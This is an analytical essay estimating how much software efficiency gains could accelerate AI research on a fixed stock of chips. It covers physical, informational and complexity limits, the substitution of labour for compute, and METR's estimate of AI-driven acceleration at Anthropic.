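Language models already train around the clock on trillions of tokens of text that engineers have selected. They therefore have much of the benefit that the table lists under more data, relevance and data quality, yet they still need more compute than a person. This does not make the sum wrong, because the total gain is the same whichever route a laboratory takes, but it means that most of the gain has to come from better learning algorithms. A laboratory would need a method that learns as much from each data point as a brain does and keeps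 improving when given a thousand times more data, and no known learner does both.

Data quality may be the exception. Patel and Han measured a 12× gain from six years of improvements in web data, so an upper end of 300× for the best possible curriculum is not outlandish. However, their 2019 baseline data was probably worse than the education a human expert gets.

### More capability or cheaper training

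A laboratory can use an efficiency gain to reach the same capability with less compute or to get more capability from the same compute. The orders of magnitude in Davidson and Houlden's estimate refer to gains in capability. They think the room for reducing compute could be much smaller, since no method could train a human-level system with the compute that GPT-4 uses to produce a single token.

They need the distinction because, by their own numbers, savings of 4 to 10 OOMs beyond human learning would let a laboratory train the equal of a human expert with between 10^14 and 10^20 FLOP. One H100 would perform 10^14 FLOP in about a quarter of a second.

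The two readings give different results for scale-dependent algorithms. Their gains are larger at larger scales, which favours Forethought's reading, but much of the evidence behind the estimate measures savings in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The comparison with the brain does this by setting 10^28 FLOP against 10^24 for a similar level of ability, and most of the historical record also measures savings. Davidson and Houlden note that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years and that Epoch AI found no period with a much larger gain. They offer this as a reason to doubt a total of 6 to 16 OOMs. The reason is weaker than it looks, because the record measures savings at a fixed and rather low level of ability, where there is less room for them.

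If the ceiling is 16 OOMs above a run of 10^28 FLOP in terms of capability, the best possible system would be as good as one that present methods could train with 10^44 FLOP, which is a thousand times Cotra's estimate of the computation done by the whole of evolution. Scaling laws come from runs many OOMs smaller, and nobody could collect enough data for a run that large. There is no way to know what present methods would produce at that scale, so the claim that software has 16 OOMs of headroom has no clear meaning at its upper end.

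The distinction also matters for automated research. In the model in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, greater capability lets AI systems take over more research tasks, while greater efficiency gets more output from the same chips on tasks they already do. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both. A single count of orders of magnitude doesn't show which of the two a laboratory would get.

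### Starting from recent training runs

Both Forethought estimates assumed training runs much larger than many current ones. Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*.

This changes the first step of the calculation. If a system trained with 10^26 FLOP matches a human expert per unit of running compute, it is only 10^26/10^24, or 100 times, less efficient at learning than a person. The gap is 2 OOMs instead of 4 or 5, and smaller still for the smaller runs. The result depends as much on the estimate for the brain as on the training run:

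| Training run | Gap if a lifetime takes 10^22 FLOP | Gap if it takes 10^24 FLOP | Gap if it takes 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (upper bound for most 2026 Claude models) | 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs | None |
| 10^28 FLOP (August 2025 estimate) | 6 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs |
| 10^29 FLOP (February 2025 estimate) | 7 OOMs | 5 OOMs | 3 OOMs |

With the middle estimate for the brain and the same 4 to 10 OOMs beyond it, the total headroom would be 6 to 12 OOMs. With the full range for the brain, it would be 4 to 14 OOMs. On the middle estimate, the brain would demonstrate at most 2 OOMs of headroom, and the rest would come from the table of guesses.

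A small gap would mean that present methods were already close to human efficiency, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would have less to gain by catching up with the brain.

However, the disclosure covers most models, not all, and may leave out the strongest. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3×10^26 FLOP, which would make the gap 2.5 orders of magnitude. Some of the smaller models may also have learned from the output of larger ones, in which case their own training compute leaves out some of the compute needed to produce them.

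The bigger doubt is whether these systems match an expert. The compute needed to run them is probably not the main obstacle, at least on tasks they can finish. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a simulated network attack called The Last Ones that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. If the model has 450 billion active parameters, which is Nesov's guess for some of Anthropic's Opus models, 30 million tokens take about 2.7×10^19 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would use 7.2×10^19 FLOP in 20 hours, which is roughly the same given the uncertainties.

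But one task of this kind is a narrow test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. On newer and harder tasks, the best models succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. An employer would expect an expert to succeed more often than that on three-day assignments. The harder tasks also have answers that a computer or a grader can check, whereas a researcher has to choose which questions to pursue and judge results that nobody can check quickly. People also keep learning over months of work on a project, while a finished model relies mostly on what it can keep in its context or notes.

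However, a model's training covers much more than one expert's knowledge, including law, medicine, dozens of languages and most programming tools. If only a small part of the 10^26 FLOP went towards what an AI researcher needs, the gap for that one profession would be less than 2 OOMs. Nobody knows how to divide the compute between subjects, since some of the general knowledge probably helps with research too.

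An estimate of 2 OOMs for the gap is more likely too low than too high for a system that could fully replace an expert researcher. The gap grows by one OOM for each further OOM of training compute that present methods would need to produce such a system. If they would need 10^28 FLOP, the gap is 4 OOMs, the figure Davidson and Houlden give. A laboratory limited to training runs of 10^26 FLOP would then have to gain the first 2 of those OOMs from better software before it could build the system.

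## Physical and informational limits on installed chips

The comparison with human learning suggests that present methods are far from the limit, but it doesn't show where the limit is. Physics and information theory give upper bounds, but most of the well-known ones apply to computers that nobody has built yet. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips faces much tighter and more mundane limits.

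### Landauer's limit

Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit, follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k_B × ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin). Resetting the bit to 0 removes that entropy from the computer. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T this means that the computer gives off heat of at least

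k_B × T × ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9×10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3×10^20 bits.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because it takes in two numbers and returns one. With 8-bit numbers, 16 bits go in and 8 come out. Davidson and colleagues round the loss up to 10 bits per FLOP to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3×10^19 FLOP per joule. They estimate that today's chips achieve about 10^13 FLOP per joule, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude below that limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could conceivably exceed it.

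Engineers could close only part of this gap with the kind of chip they make now. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that standard silicon technology could reach 4.7×10^15 four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to hold a bit reliably, and each operation switches at least about 30 transistors. They also estimated that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and reading a single bit from memory takes about 5, so fetching one 16-bit number uses as much energy as about 500 operations.

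Either way, closing the gap requires new chips. An installed chip's transistors and wires largely determine the energy it uses per operation, and its circuits determine its peak speed. Running it more slowly might save electricity but would not produce more FLOP. Davidson and colleagues count the 6.5 OOMs as progress in chip technology, separately from software, and those OOMs add nothing to the headroom of the hypothetical laboratory with one million chips.

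### Utilisation, precision and memory

The hypothetical laboratory gets 40% of its chips' peak speed, so perfect utilisation would give it 2.5 times as much computing (1/0.4). Many real workloads run below 40%, so their maximum gain is larger.

Meta reported 38% to 43% utilization for Llama 3.1, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives only 21% for pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300 chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) found that measured training jobs in large clusters at Nvidia averaged about 20% over two weeks, well below the 35% to 50% it describes as healthy. Some reported figures are wrong. One job appeared to run at 54% but achieved only 26%, because its software miscounted operations. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5%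 to 20% for reinforcement learning.

| Workload | Utilisation | Gain at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 training | 38% to 43% | 2.3× to 2.6× |
| Beam pretraining | 21% | 4.8× |
| Training in Nvidia's clusters | About 20% | 5× |
| Reinforcement learning (Epoch AI's assumption) | 5% to 20% | 5× to 20× |

Reinforcement learning has low utilisation because the model has to generate a lot of text, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it can do so. An H100 can read only about 3.35×10^12 bytes per second from its memory, or one byte for every 300 FLOP it could perform with 16-bit numbers. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and each 16-bit parameter occupies 2 bytes. A chip that wrote one answer at a time would therefore use about 0.3% of its peak speed. Writing several hundred answers at once lets the chip use each parameter it reads for all of them, but each answer also needs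 memory for its own earlier text, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that a chip doing this kind of work can look fully busy while its utilisation is low.

A laboratory can also double an H100's speed by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, but the chip has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia introduced those with its next generation, Blackwell. In theory, 4-bit arithmetic on Blackwell chips is at least four times as fast as 16-bit, but the gain in practice can be much smaller. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a small language model, gives an overall speed-up of about 20%, with some of the work still done at higher precision.

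Rounding the numbers also does some harm to training. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in 4-bit format, with a loss close to that of an 8-bit run. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) came within about 1% of the loss of 16-bit training after a trillion tokens, but only by keeping the last 15% of the layers at 16 bits. When they used 4 bits in every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens.

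A 1% higher loss could cancel a 20% speed-up. If half the loss is reducible and the scaling exponent is 0.1 (both illustrative values), a 1% higher loss means a 2% higher reducible loss, which is equivalent to dividing training compute by 1.02^10, or about 1.2.

The design of AI chips also favours some learning methods over others, because the chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply matrices. According to Pedersen and colleagues, each processor block on an H100 can do 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle on these circuits, but only 256 32-bit operations on its general-purpose ones. A learning method that could not use the matrix circuits would need about 16 times fewer operations to finish as quickly as one that could.

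Links between chips impose another limit. Light travels 16 centimetres during one cycle of an H100's clock, so a signal takes more than 600 cycles to cross a 100-metre hall. As models grow, moving data between chips can come to take longer than the arithmetic, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on routes to superintelligence and their limits. New interconnects might solve this, but a laboratory with a fixed stock can't install them. Methods that need constant communication between distant chips will run slowly there, however few operations they use.

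Raising utilisation from 40% to 100% and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would together give a 5× gain, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. A laboratory with Blackwell chips that starts at 20% utilisation and 16 bits could in theory gain 20× or a little more. A more realistic gain for that laboratory is about 3×, from raising utilisation to 50% and getting a 20% speed-up from lower precision. Any further gain has to come from methods that need fewer operations, as would nearly all of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude that Forethought proposed.

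### The entropy floor

A better method might need far fewer operations, but it cannot learn what its data do not contain. For pretraining loss, information theory makes this exact:

loss = entropy of the text + the model's error.

Suppose a phrase is followed by either of two words equally often, and nothing in the earlier text indicates which. A perfect model gives each word a probability of 50% and has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A model that gives them 80% and 20% has an average loss of 0.92, so its error is 0.22. Training can reduce this error to zero, but it can't reduce the average loss below 0.69, which is the entropy.

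*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates this entropy with E, the floor in the scaling law. Extra context, such as the name of a text's author, can lower part of this entropy, but the rest is irreducible.

In practice, researchers estimate E by extending a fitted curve, and the result may only be the level that one family of models is approaching. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives a fitted floor of 0.317 per byte of recent text and a loss of 0.334 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best model measured. By this fit, only 5% of that model's loss is reducible, but a different kind of model might go below the floor, and the paper states that its losses are not estimates of the entropy.

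Even if the true floor were that close, capability could still rise a lot, because the tokens that matter most are rare. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 99%, the average loss falls by only ln(99)/10,000, or about 0.0005. That drop would be hard to see on a chart, even though the model has gone from almost always wrong to almost always right on those problems. Reinforcement learning can also raise capability without any change in the loss.

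A computer of limited power may also be unable to reduce its loss to the entropy of the text. A document might contain a 1,000-digit number followed by its two prime factors. The number determines the factors, so they add no entropy, but no known method could find them on existing chips within a lifetime. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the standard measures of information, which assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Some of the loss that remains on a fixed stock of chips will therefore come from a shortage of computation, even where the text leaves no real uncertainty.

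In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) derived a different bound, which limits how often anyone could recover a speaker's meaning from the words alone. They tested it on artificial languages, Mandarin sentences with omitted pronouns, and descriptions of colours. A learner can exceed the bound by knowing the situation, but not by reading more text. The bound also applies to people who have only the text, so it gives no reason to expect AI capability to stop near human ability.

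### What a network can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage by training transformers on random data, which have no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorising them. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, they memorised until they reached capacity and then began to generalise. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a result that models store 2 bits per parameter when they see each fact 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when they see it 100 times.

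At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can store 450 gigabytes. A training set of 15 trillion tokens is about 60 terabytes of text. At DeepSeek's loss of 0.334 nats per byte (0.48 bits), storing the part of that text the model can't predict would take about 3.6 terabytes. This is eight times the model's capacity, so a model of this size can't retain most of the details in its training text.

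No training algorithm can remove this limit for isolated facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters. But a model can look facts up if the laboratory keeps them on ordinary disks. General rules need much less room than isolated facts. For example, the procedure for long division fits on a page and can be used to solve any number of problems.

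The same kind of limit applies to a model's working memory. Some architectures save space by condensing everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) proves what this costs. If the memory holds B bits and the text contains N unrelated facts of b bits each, the load is

x = N·b/B.

If a model is given x times as many facts as its memory can hold, and x is above 1, it loses at least b·(1 − 1/x) bits per fact, where b is the number of bits in each fact. With twice as many facts as the memory can hold, it loses at least half the information in them. The bound doesn't apply to facts that follow a pattern, because the model can compress them.

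### Learning more from the same text

Genewein and colleagues cite a forecast that AI developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade. This would affect a laboratory with fixed chips less than one that is expanding, because a run of fixed size can process only a limited number of tokens. The invented laboratory's 100-day run of 3.5×10^26 FLOP could train a model with a trillion active parameters on about 58 trillion tokens, which is only about four passes through a collection of 15 trillion.

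*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models learned nearly as much from up to four passes over the same text as from fresh text. They continued to gain noticeably until about the sixteenth pass and stopped gaining at around the fortieth. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds that a model still learns something useful from each repetition but also overfits, meaning that it learns accidental details of the text. Overfitting is worse for larger models and smaller collections of text.

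A contest called slowrun allows only 100 million tokens of web text but almost unlimited computing. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), strong regularisation and ensembling keep helping there long after ordinary training would overfit. Strong regularisation discourages memorising, and ensembling averages the predictions of several models. Training many models separately takes a lot of computing, so *q0* (2026) draws its ensemble from models at different points in a continuing training run.

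Training on rewritten versions of the text also helps. An ensemble's loss levels off as it gains members, and in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) three ways of rewriting the text each lowered that level by at least 0.12. But if the rewriting model was trained on much more text than the model learning from its output, part of this gain is distillation. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), paraphrasing worked better for small models with little text and plain repetition for larger models with more text, and the returns to extra compute eventually levelled off.

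These techniques mostly use extra computing to make up for missing data, which is a poor trade for a laboratory short of chips. Some also take too long. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that reaching the lowest possible loss on a fixed collection can require an impractical number of sequential training steps. Moving chips from other work would not remove that delay. The experiments used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the trade-off between computing and data at frontier scale is uncertain.

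A learning algorithm that needed less data would be much more valuable. Such algorithms exist in nature, since children learn from many orders of magnitude less data than language models do (Frank, 2026, *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*).

### Synthetic data and practice

Computation can turn what existing data only implies into usable knowledge. In information theory, processing a text cannot add information about the world that the text did not already contain, but this limit, too, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The rules of chess take up a page or two and logically determine the best move in every position, yet nobody can find those moves just by reading the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training by playing against itself, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence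 race*.

This works when a computer can check the result, as in games, mathematics and much of programming. Without a check, it can fail. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and may get worse. They suggest that a model could instead use extra computation to improve its answers, then train on the improved versions.

Practice takes a lot of chip time, however. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does. Pretraining gives feedback on every token. If a model writes 10,000 tokens and learns only whether its final answer was right, it gets at most one bit. If it succeeds 1% of the time, it gets an average of 0.08 bits per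 attempt. These bits can be unusually valuable because they concern success at the task itself, but getting them requires long stretches of text generation, which uses the laboratory's chips least efficiently.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between the amount of data, its quality, and the range of skills it covers. Forethought does not expect the amount to be a serious obstacle, because better algorithms need less data and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Quality is more of a concern. So far, improving data has mostly meant bringing it closer to the best that human experts can produce. Beyond that level, AI systems would have to create better examples than any they had seen. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer are easier than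 solving it.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* is less optimistic about coverage. It argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that the data needed for most tasks do not exist, a lack that neither better sample efficiency nor simulation can make up for. It adds that automated researchers couldn't judge success at tasks they did not yet understand. Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained models do. The transformer, for example, was developed for text but also works for images and sound.

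The objection is strong for skills such as surgery or running a factory, where practice happens outside the data centre. It is much weaker for AI research, because the laboratory does that work itself and can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss. Each measurement uses some of its chips, but the supply of practice problems will not run out. With a fixed set of chips, AI systems are therefore likely to improve further at AI research than at most other work before data limits them.

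### Finitely many programs

Fixed hardware has a maximum capability because its memory can hold only a finite number of different programs. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory holds 6.4×10^11 bits, so its memory can be in at most 2^(6.4×10^11) different states, a number with about 190 billion digits, and no more programs than that can fit in it. On any measure of capability, at least one of these programs must score at least as high as every other, and no software can exceed that score on the chip. Adding more chips or disks increases the number of possible programs, but the number remains finite.

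The proof shows that a pocket calculator and a data centre each have a best program, but not how good either program is. No software could turn the calculator into an expert, because its few kilobytes of memory cannot hold even the vocabulary an expert uses. The invented laboratory's million chips have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 6.4×10^17 bits in total. That is hundreds of times the number of synapses in the brain, so they do not face the same limit.

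A laboratory might also stop well short of the best program on the list. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes the limits of a hardware paradigm from those of an algorithmic one, and points out that the best possible neural network might be far below the best use of the same computing power. A proof that neural networks had reached their limit would therefore not show that the chips could do no more.

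### Lower bounds from complexity theory

Complexity theory studies how many steps a problem requires, whatever program solves it. Sometimes the minimum is known almost exactly. A program that sorts n items by comparing pairs has to distinguish n! possible orders, and in the worst case each comparison rules out at most half of those that remain, so the program needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons. For a million items, that is 18.5 million. Merge sort, a standard method from the 1940s, never needs more than 19 million, so no comparison method can improve on its worst case by more than about 3%.

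For most useful problems, the known bounds are much weaker. Multiplying two n × n matrices, the operation on which AI chips spend most of their time, takes about 2n³ steps by the method taught in school. The best general lower bound grows only as n², which is roughly the work of reading the matrices and writing the answer. For matrices with 16,384 rows, the school method and the lower bound differ by about 4 orders of magnitude. Methods that use somewhat fewer steps have existed since 1969, but nobody knows how much of the gap software could close.

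Many stronger bounds depend on unproven conjectures. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain logic puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they grow, whatever the method. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it. They also note that complexity bounds usually describe the worst case, while approximate methods often do well on the problems people actually have. For example, delivery companies plan good routes even though finding the best route is, in general, intractable.

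Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical ideal learner with no limit on its computing power. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and gives simpler ones more weight. No agent has a higher average score across all computable tasks when simpler tasks are given more weight in the same way. If the shortest program that describes how the data arise is K bits long, AIXI's prediction method, Solomonoff induction, has a total error of at most K × ln 2 over an endless stream of data. For a process that takes 10^9 bits to describe, that limit is about 7×10^8. A language model with an average error of 0.1 per token would exceed it after 7 billion tokens, a tiny part of a modern training run.

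By this standard, present methods are very far from the limit on learning from data. But AIXI is uncomputable, and the crudest approximations to it need rapidly growing amounts of computing to improve steadily. The bound therefore cannot be used to estimate how many OOMs could be gained on real chips. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that physical, logical and complexity limits rule out an all-powerful system, but rarely determine whether a particular capability is possible.

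A pocket calculator that makes 1,000 comparisons a second needs more than five hours to sort a million items in the worst case, whatever program it runs. This minimum follows from complexity theory. Nobody has proved a similar minimum for doing AI research, or even found a way to state the problem precisely enough to try.

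## Whether research effort can replace experiment compute

Known laws of physics and computation allow far better methods on existing chips, but someone still has to find them. The argument's fourth premise is that automated researchers could find them without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of experiment compute among the reasons better AI might stop speeding up research, along with shortages of human labour, training compute and chips for running the AI systems.

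Suppose the invented laboratory with one million chips has 1,000 researchers and gives them 300,000 chips for experiments, or 300 each. It then replaces each person with 30 automated researchers who are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, which is how Forethought defines full automation. Labour grows 900-fold, while experiment compute stays the same. Each automated researcher gets 10 chips and does 30 days' worth of human thinking in a day, so it has a third of a chip-day of compute for each day's worth of thought, compared with 300 chip-days for a human researcher.

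### Elasticity of substitution

How much the extra labour helps depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a buyer looking for the cheapest mix changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because nobody buys extra left shoes when right ones become expensive. Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

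At σ = 1, labour and compute trade off in a simple way:

pace of software progress = labour^α × compute^(1−α)

where α is between 0 and 1 and reflects how much labour matters. If α is 0.5, a laboratory that loses half its experiment compute can keep its pace by doubling its labour. A hundred times more labour on the same chips gives ten times the pace. The returns diminish, but they never run out.

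At σ = 0, the scarcer input determines how fast research progresses. A laboratory that already has enough researchers to keep its chips busy gains nothing from hiring more, however good they are.

Both are special cases of one formula. With labour (L) and experiment compute (C) measured relative to their starting levels and given equal weight, it is

pace = (½·L^ρ + ½·C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

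The table applies the formula to 900 times more labour on unchanged chips, before any allowance for researchers getting in each other's way.

| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 900× labour | Highest pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 8× | 16× |
| 1 | 30× | No limit |
| 2 | 240× | No limit |

If σ is below 1, adding labour alone can raise the pace only up to a ceiling. That ceiling can be high; at σ = 0.9, for example, it is 512×. Fixed chips would therefore prevent a large speed-up only if σ were well below 1, so showing that labour and compute are complements isn't enough.

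### Why 900 times more labour gives 15 times the pace

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1 and set α to 0.5. They also allow for the difficulty of working in parallel. Thirty researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work, so Davidson and Houlden raise the number of researchers to the power of 0.6 before counting it as labour. Thinking faster carries no such penalty. The calculation is then

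effective labour = 30^0.6 × 30 ≈ 231,

pace = 231^0.5 ≈ 15.

The 30-fold rise in numbers contributes 2.8× to the result and the 30-fold rise in speed contributes 5.5×. Under the same formula, 900 times as many researchers at human speed would give only 7.7×, while the original number thinking 900 times as fast would give 30×. An AI company that can choose between more copies and faster ones should therefore prefer speed, as far as its chips allow.

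The formula probably overstates the benefit of thinking faster, though. Faster thinking doesn't shorten a two-week experiment, so a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast waits the equivalent of 14 months for the result. It can plan or run other experiments in the meantime, but after a while it will have little left to think about until the data arrive.

The result also depends heavily on the exponent of 0.6. The economist Philip Trammell, writing for Epoch AI in July 2026, argues that the need to divide work up and recombine the results limits what very large numbers of researchers can add. The overlapping gains that Gundlach and colleagues found among the parts of a modern Transformer illustrate this problem. If thirty teams each find an improvement, somebody has to check which of them still help in combination. There are 435 possible pairs, and a thousand teams would produce almost half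 a million. Testing even a well-chosen selection of pairs uses experiment compute, the input that hasn't grown.

Automated researchers may be better than people at some of the work of replacing experiment compute with research effort, because copies of one system can read each other's notes in full and don't need months to get to know a project. They may also be worse at trying a range of ideas, because copies with the same training are likely to think of the same ones. An exponent estimated from human research doesn't show which effect is larger.

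### What researchers expect

Davidson and Houlden checked their 15× estimate against several others. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much full automation, defined in the same way, would speed up AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2× to 20×, with a geometric mean of 5×. Since Davidson and Houlden attributed half of past progress to software, they converted that mean to a 10× speed-up of software progress. When the same researchers estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the total came to 14×, or 28× for software.

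These numbers are rough. The same five people gave answers that differed almost threefold depending on the wording of the question, and none of them had worked in a laboratory with 900 times its present labour.

AI 2027 asked researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of their compute, and they thought they would make progress about 40% more slowly. Using this answer and a few other assumptions, it estimated that full automation would speed up software progress by 21×.

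A loss of only 40% from a tenfold cut in compute seems like strong evidence that research effort can replace compute. In the formula with σ = 1, it implies that compute has an exponent of 0.22, because 0.1^0.22 is about 0.6. Labour would then have an exponent of 0.78, so 900 times more labour would give about 200 times the pace, before any penalty for parallel work.

But the same survey answer also fits a function in which labour and compute are strong complements. With σ = 0.5 and a weight of about 7% on compute, a tenfold cut in compute again slows research by 40%, but 900 times as much labour gives only 13 times the pace, and unlimited labour gives less than 14. Researchers who lose some of their chips can start by dropping their least useful experiments, so a first cut may do little harm even where later ones would do a lot. Full automation cuts compute per unit of thought by a factor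 of 900, which is nearly three tenfold cuts in a row, and the survey provides evidence only about the first.

Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2× to 32×, with a median of 8×. They went below most of their estimates because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easier improvements before full automation arrives. The adjustment seems sensible, but the elasticity of 1 is still an assumption. If it were 0.5 with equal weights, no amount of labour could achieve more than 2×, the bottom of their range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the question for future research, noting that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour.

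### Evidence from what laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A company that wants the most research for its money will shift towards compute when chips become cheaper relative to staff. How far it shifts reveals the elasticity:

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant.

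They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the data provider PitchBook, and wages from financial statements, job postings and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. From this data they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

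They then redefined the compute input as the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run, because useful tests of new ideas may have to grow as frontier models do. With this definition, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

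The same history can support both conclusions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and companies respond by using six times as much research compute per employee. This implies an elasticity of about 2.6. Now suppose frontier training runs also grow tenfold over the same period. Each employee then has enough compute for 40% fewer frontier-sized experiments, and each experiment costs five times as much relative to wages, which implies an elasticity of about 0.3.

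Neither estimate is very reliable. Adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. The estimate based on frontier experiments has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year, which makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

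Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI suggest a very different ratio, with final training runs accounting for only about a tenth of the company's spending on research and development compute. A wrong ratio would distort the estimate only if the true ratio had changed over ten years because laboratories gradually moved chips from training to experiments or the other way round.

Even if the pessimistic result is correct, researchers could get around it by extrapolating better from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how well researchers do this, but they hold it constant, so it does not affect their estimate of σ. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale is as informative as a full-sized one, the same chips provide a thousand times as many useful experiments. Better researchers might well raise this factor by working out which small tests predict large results, so extra thought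 would in effect produce extra experiments. This is probably the most promising way for automated researchers to make up for a shortage of chips. Scale-dependent algorithms are the main obstacle, since small tests can miss them.

The estimate of σ may also not hold for conditions far from the data. Between 2014 and 2024, wages and chip prices changed gradually, and companies adjusted over years. A 900-fold rise in labour with no change in chips is well outside that experience.

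### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By late 2026, AI systems were doing enough research at the leading laboratories to provide some direct evidence. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

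METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×. The main public evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

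METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

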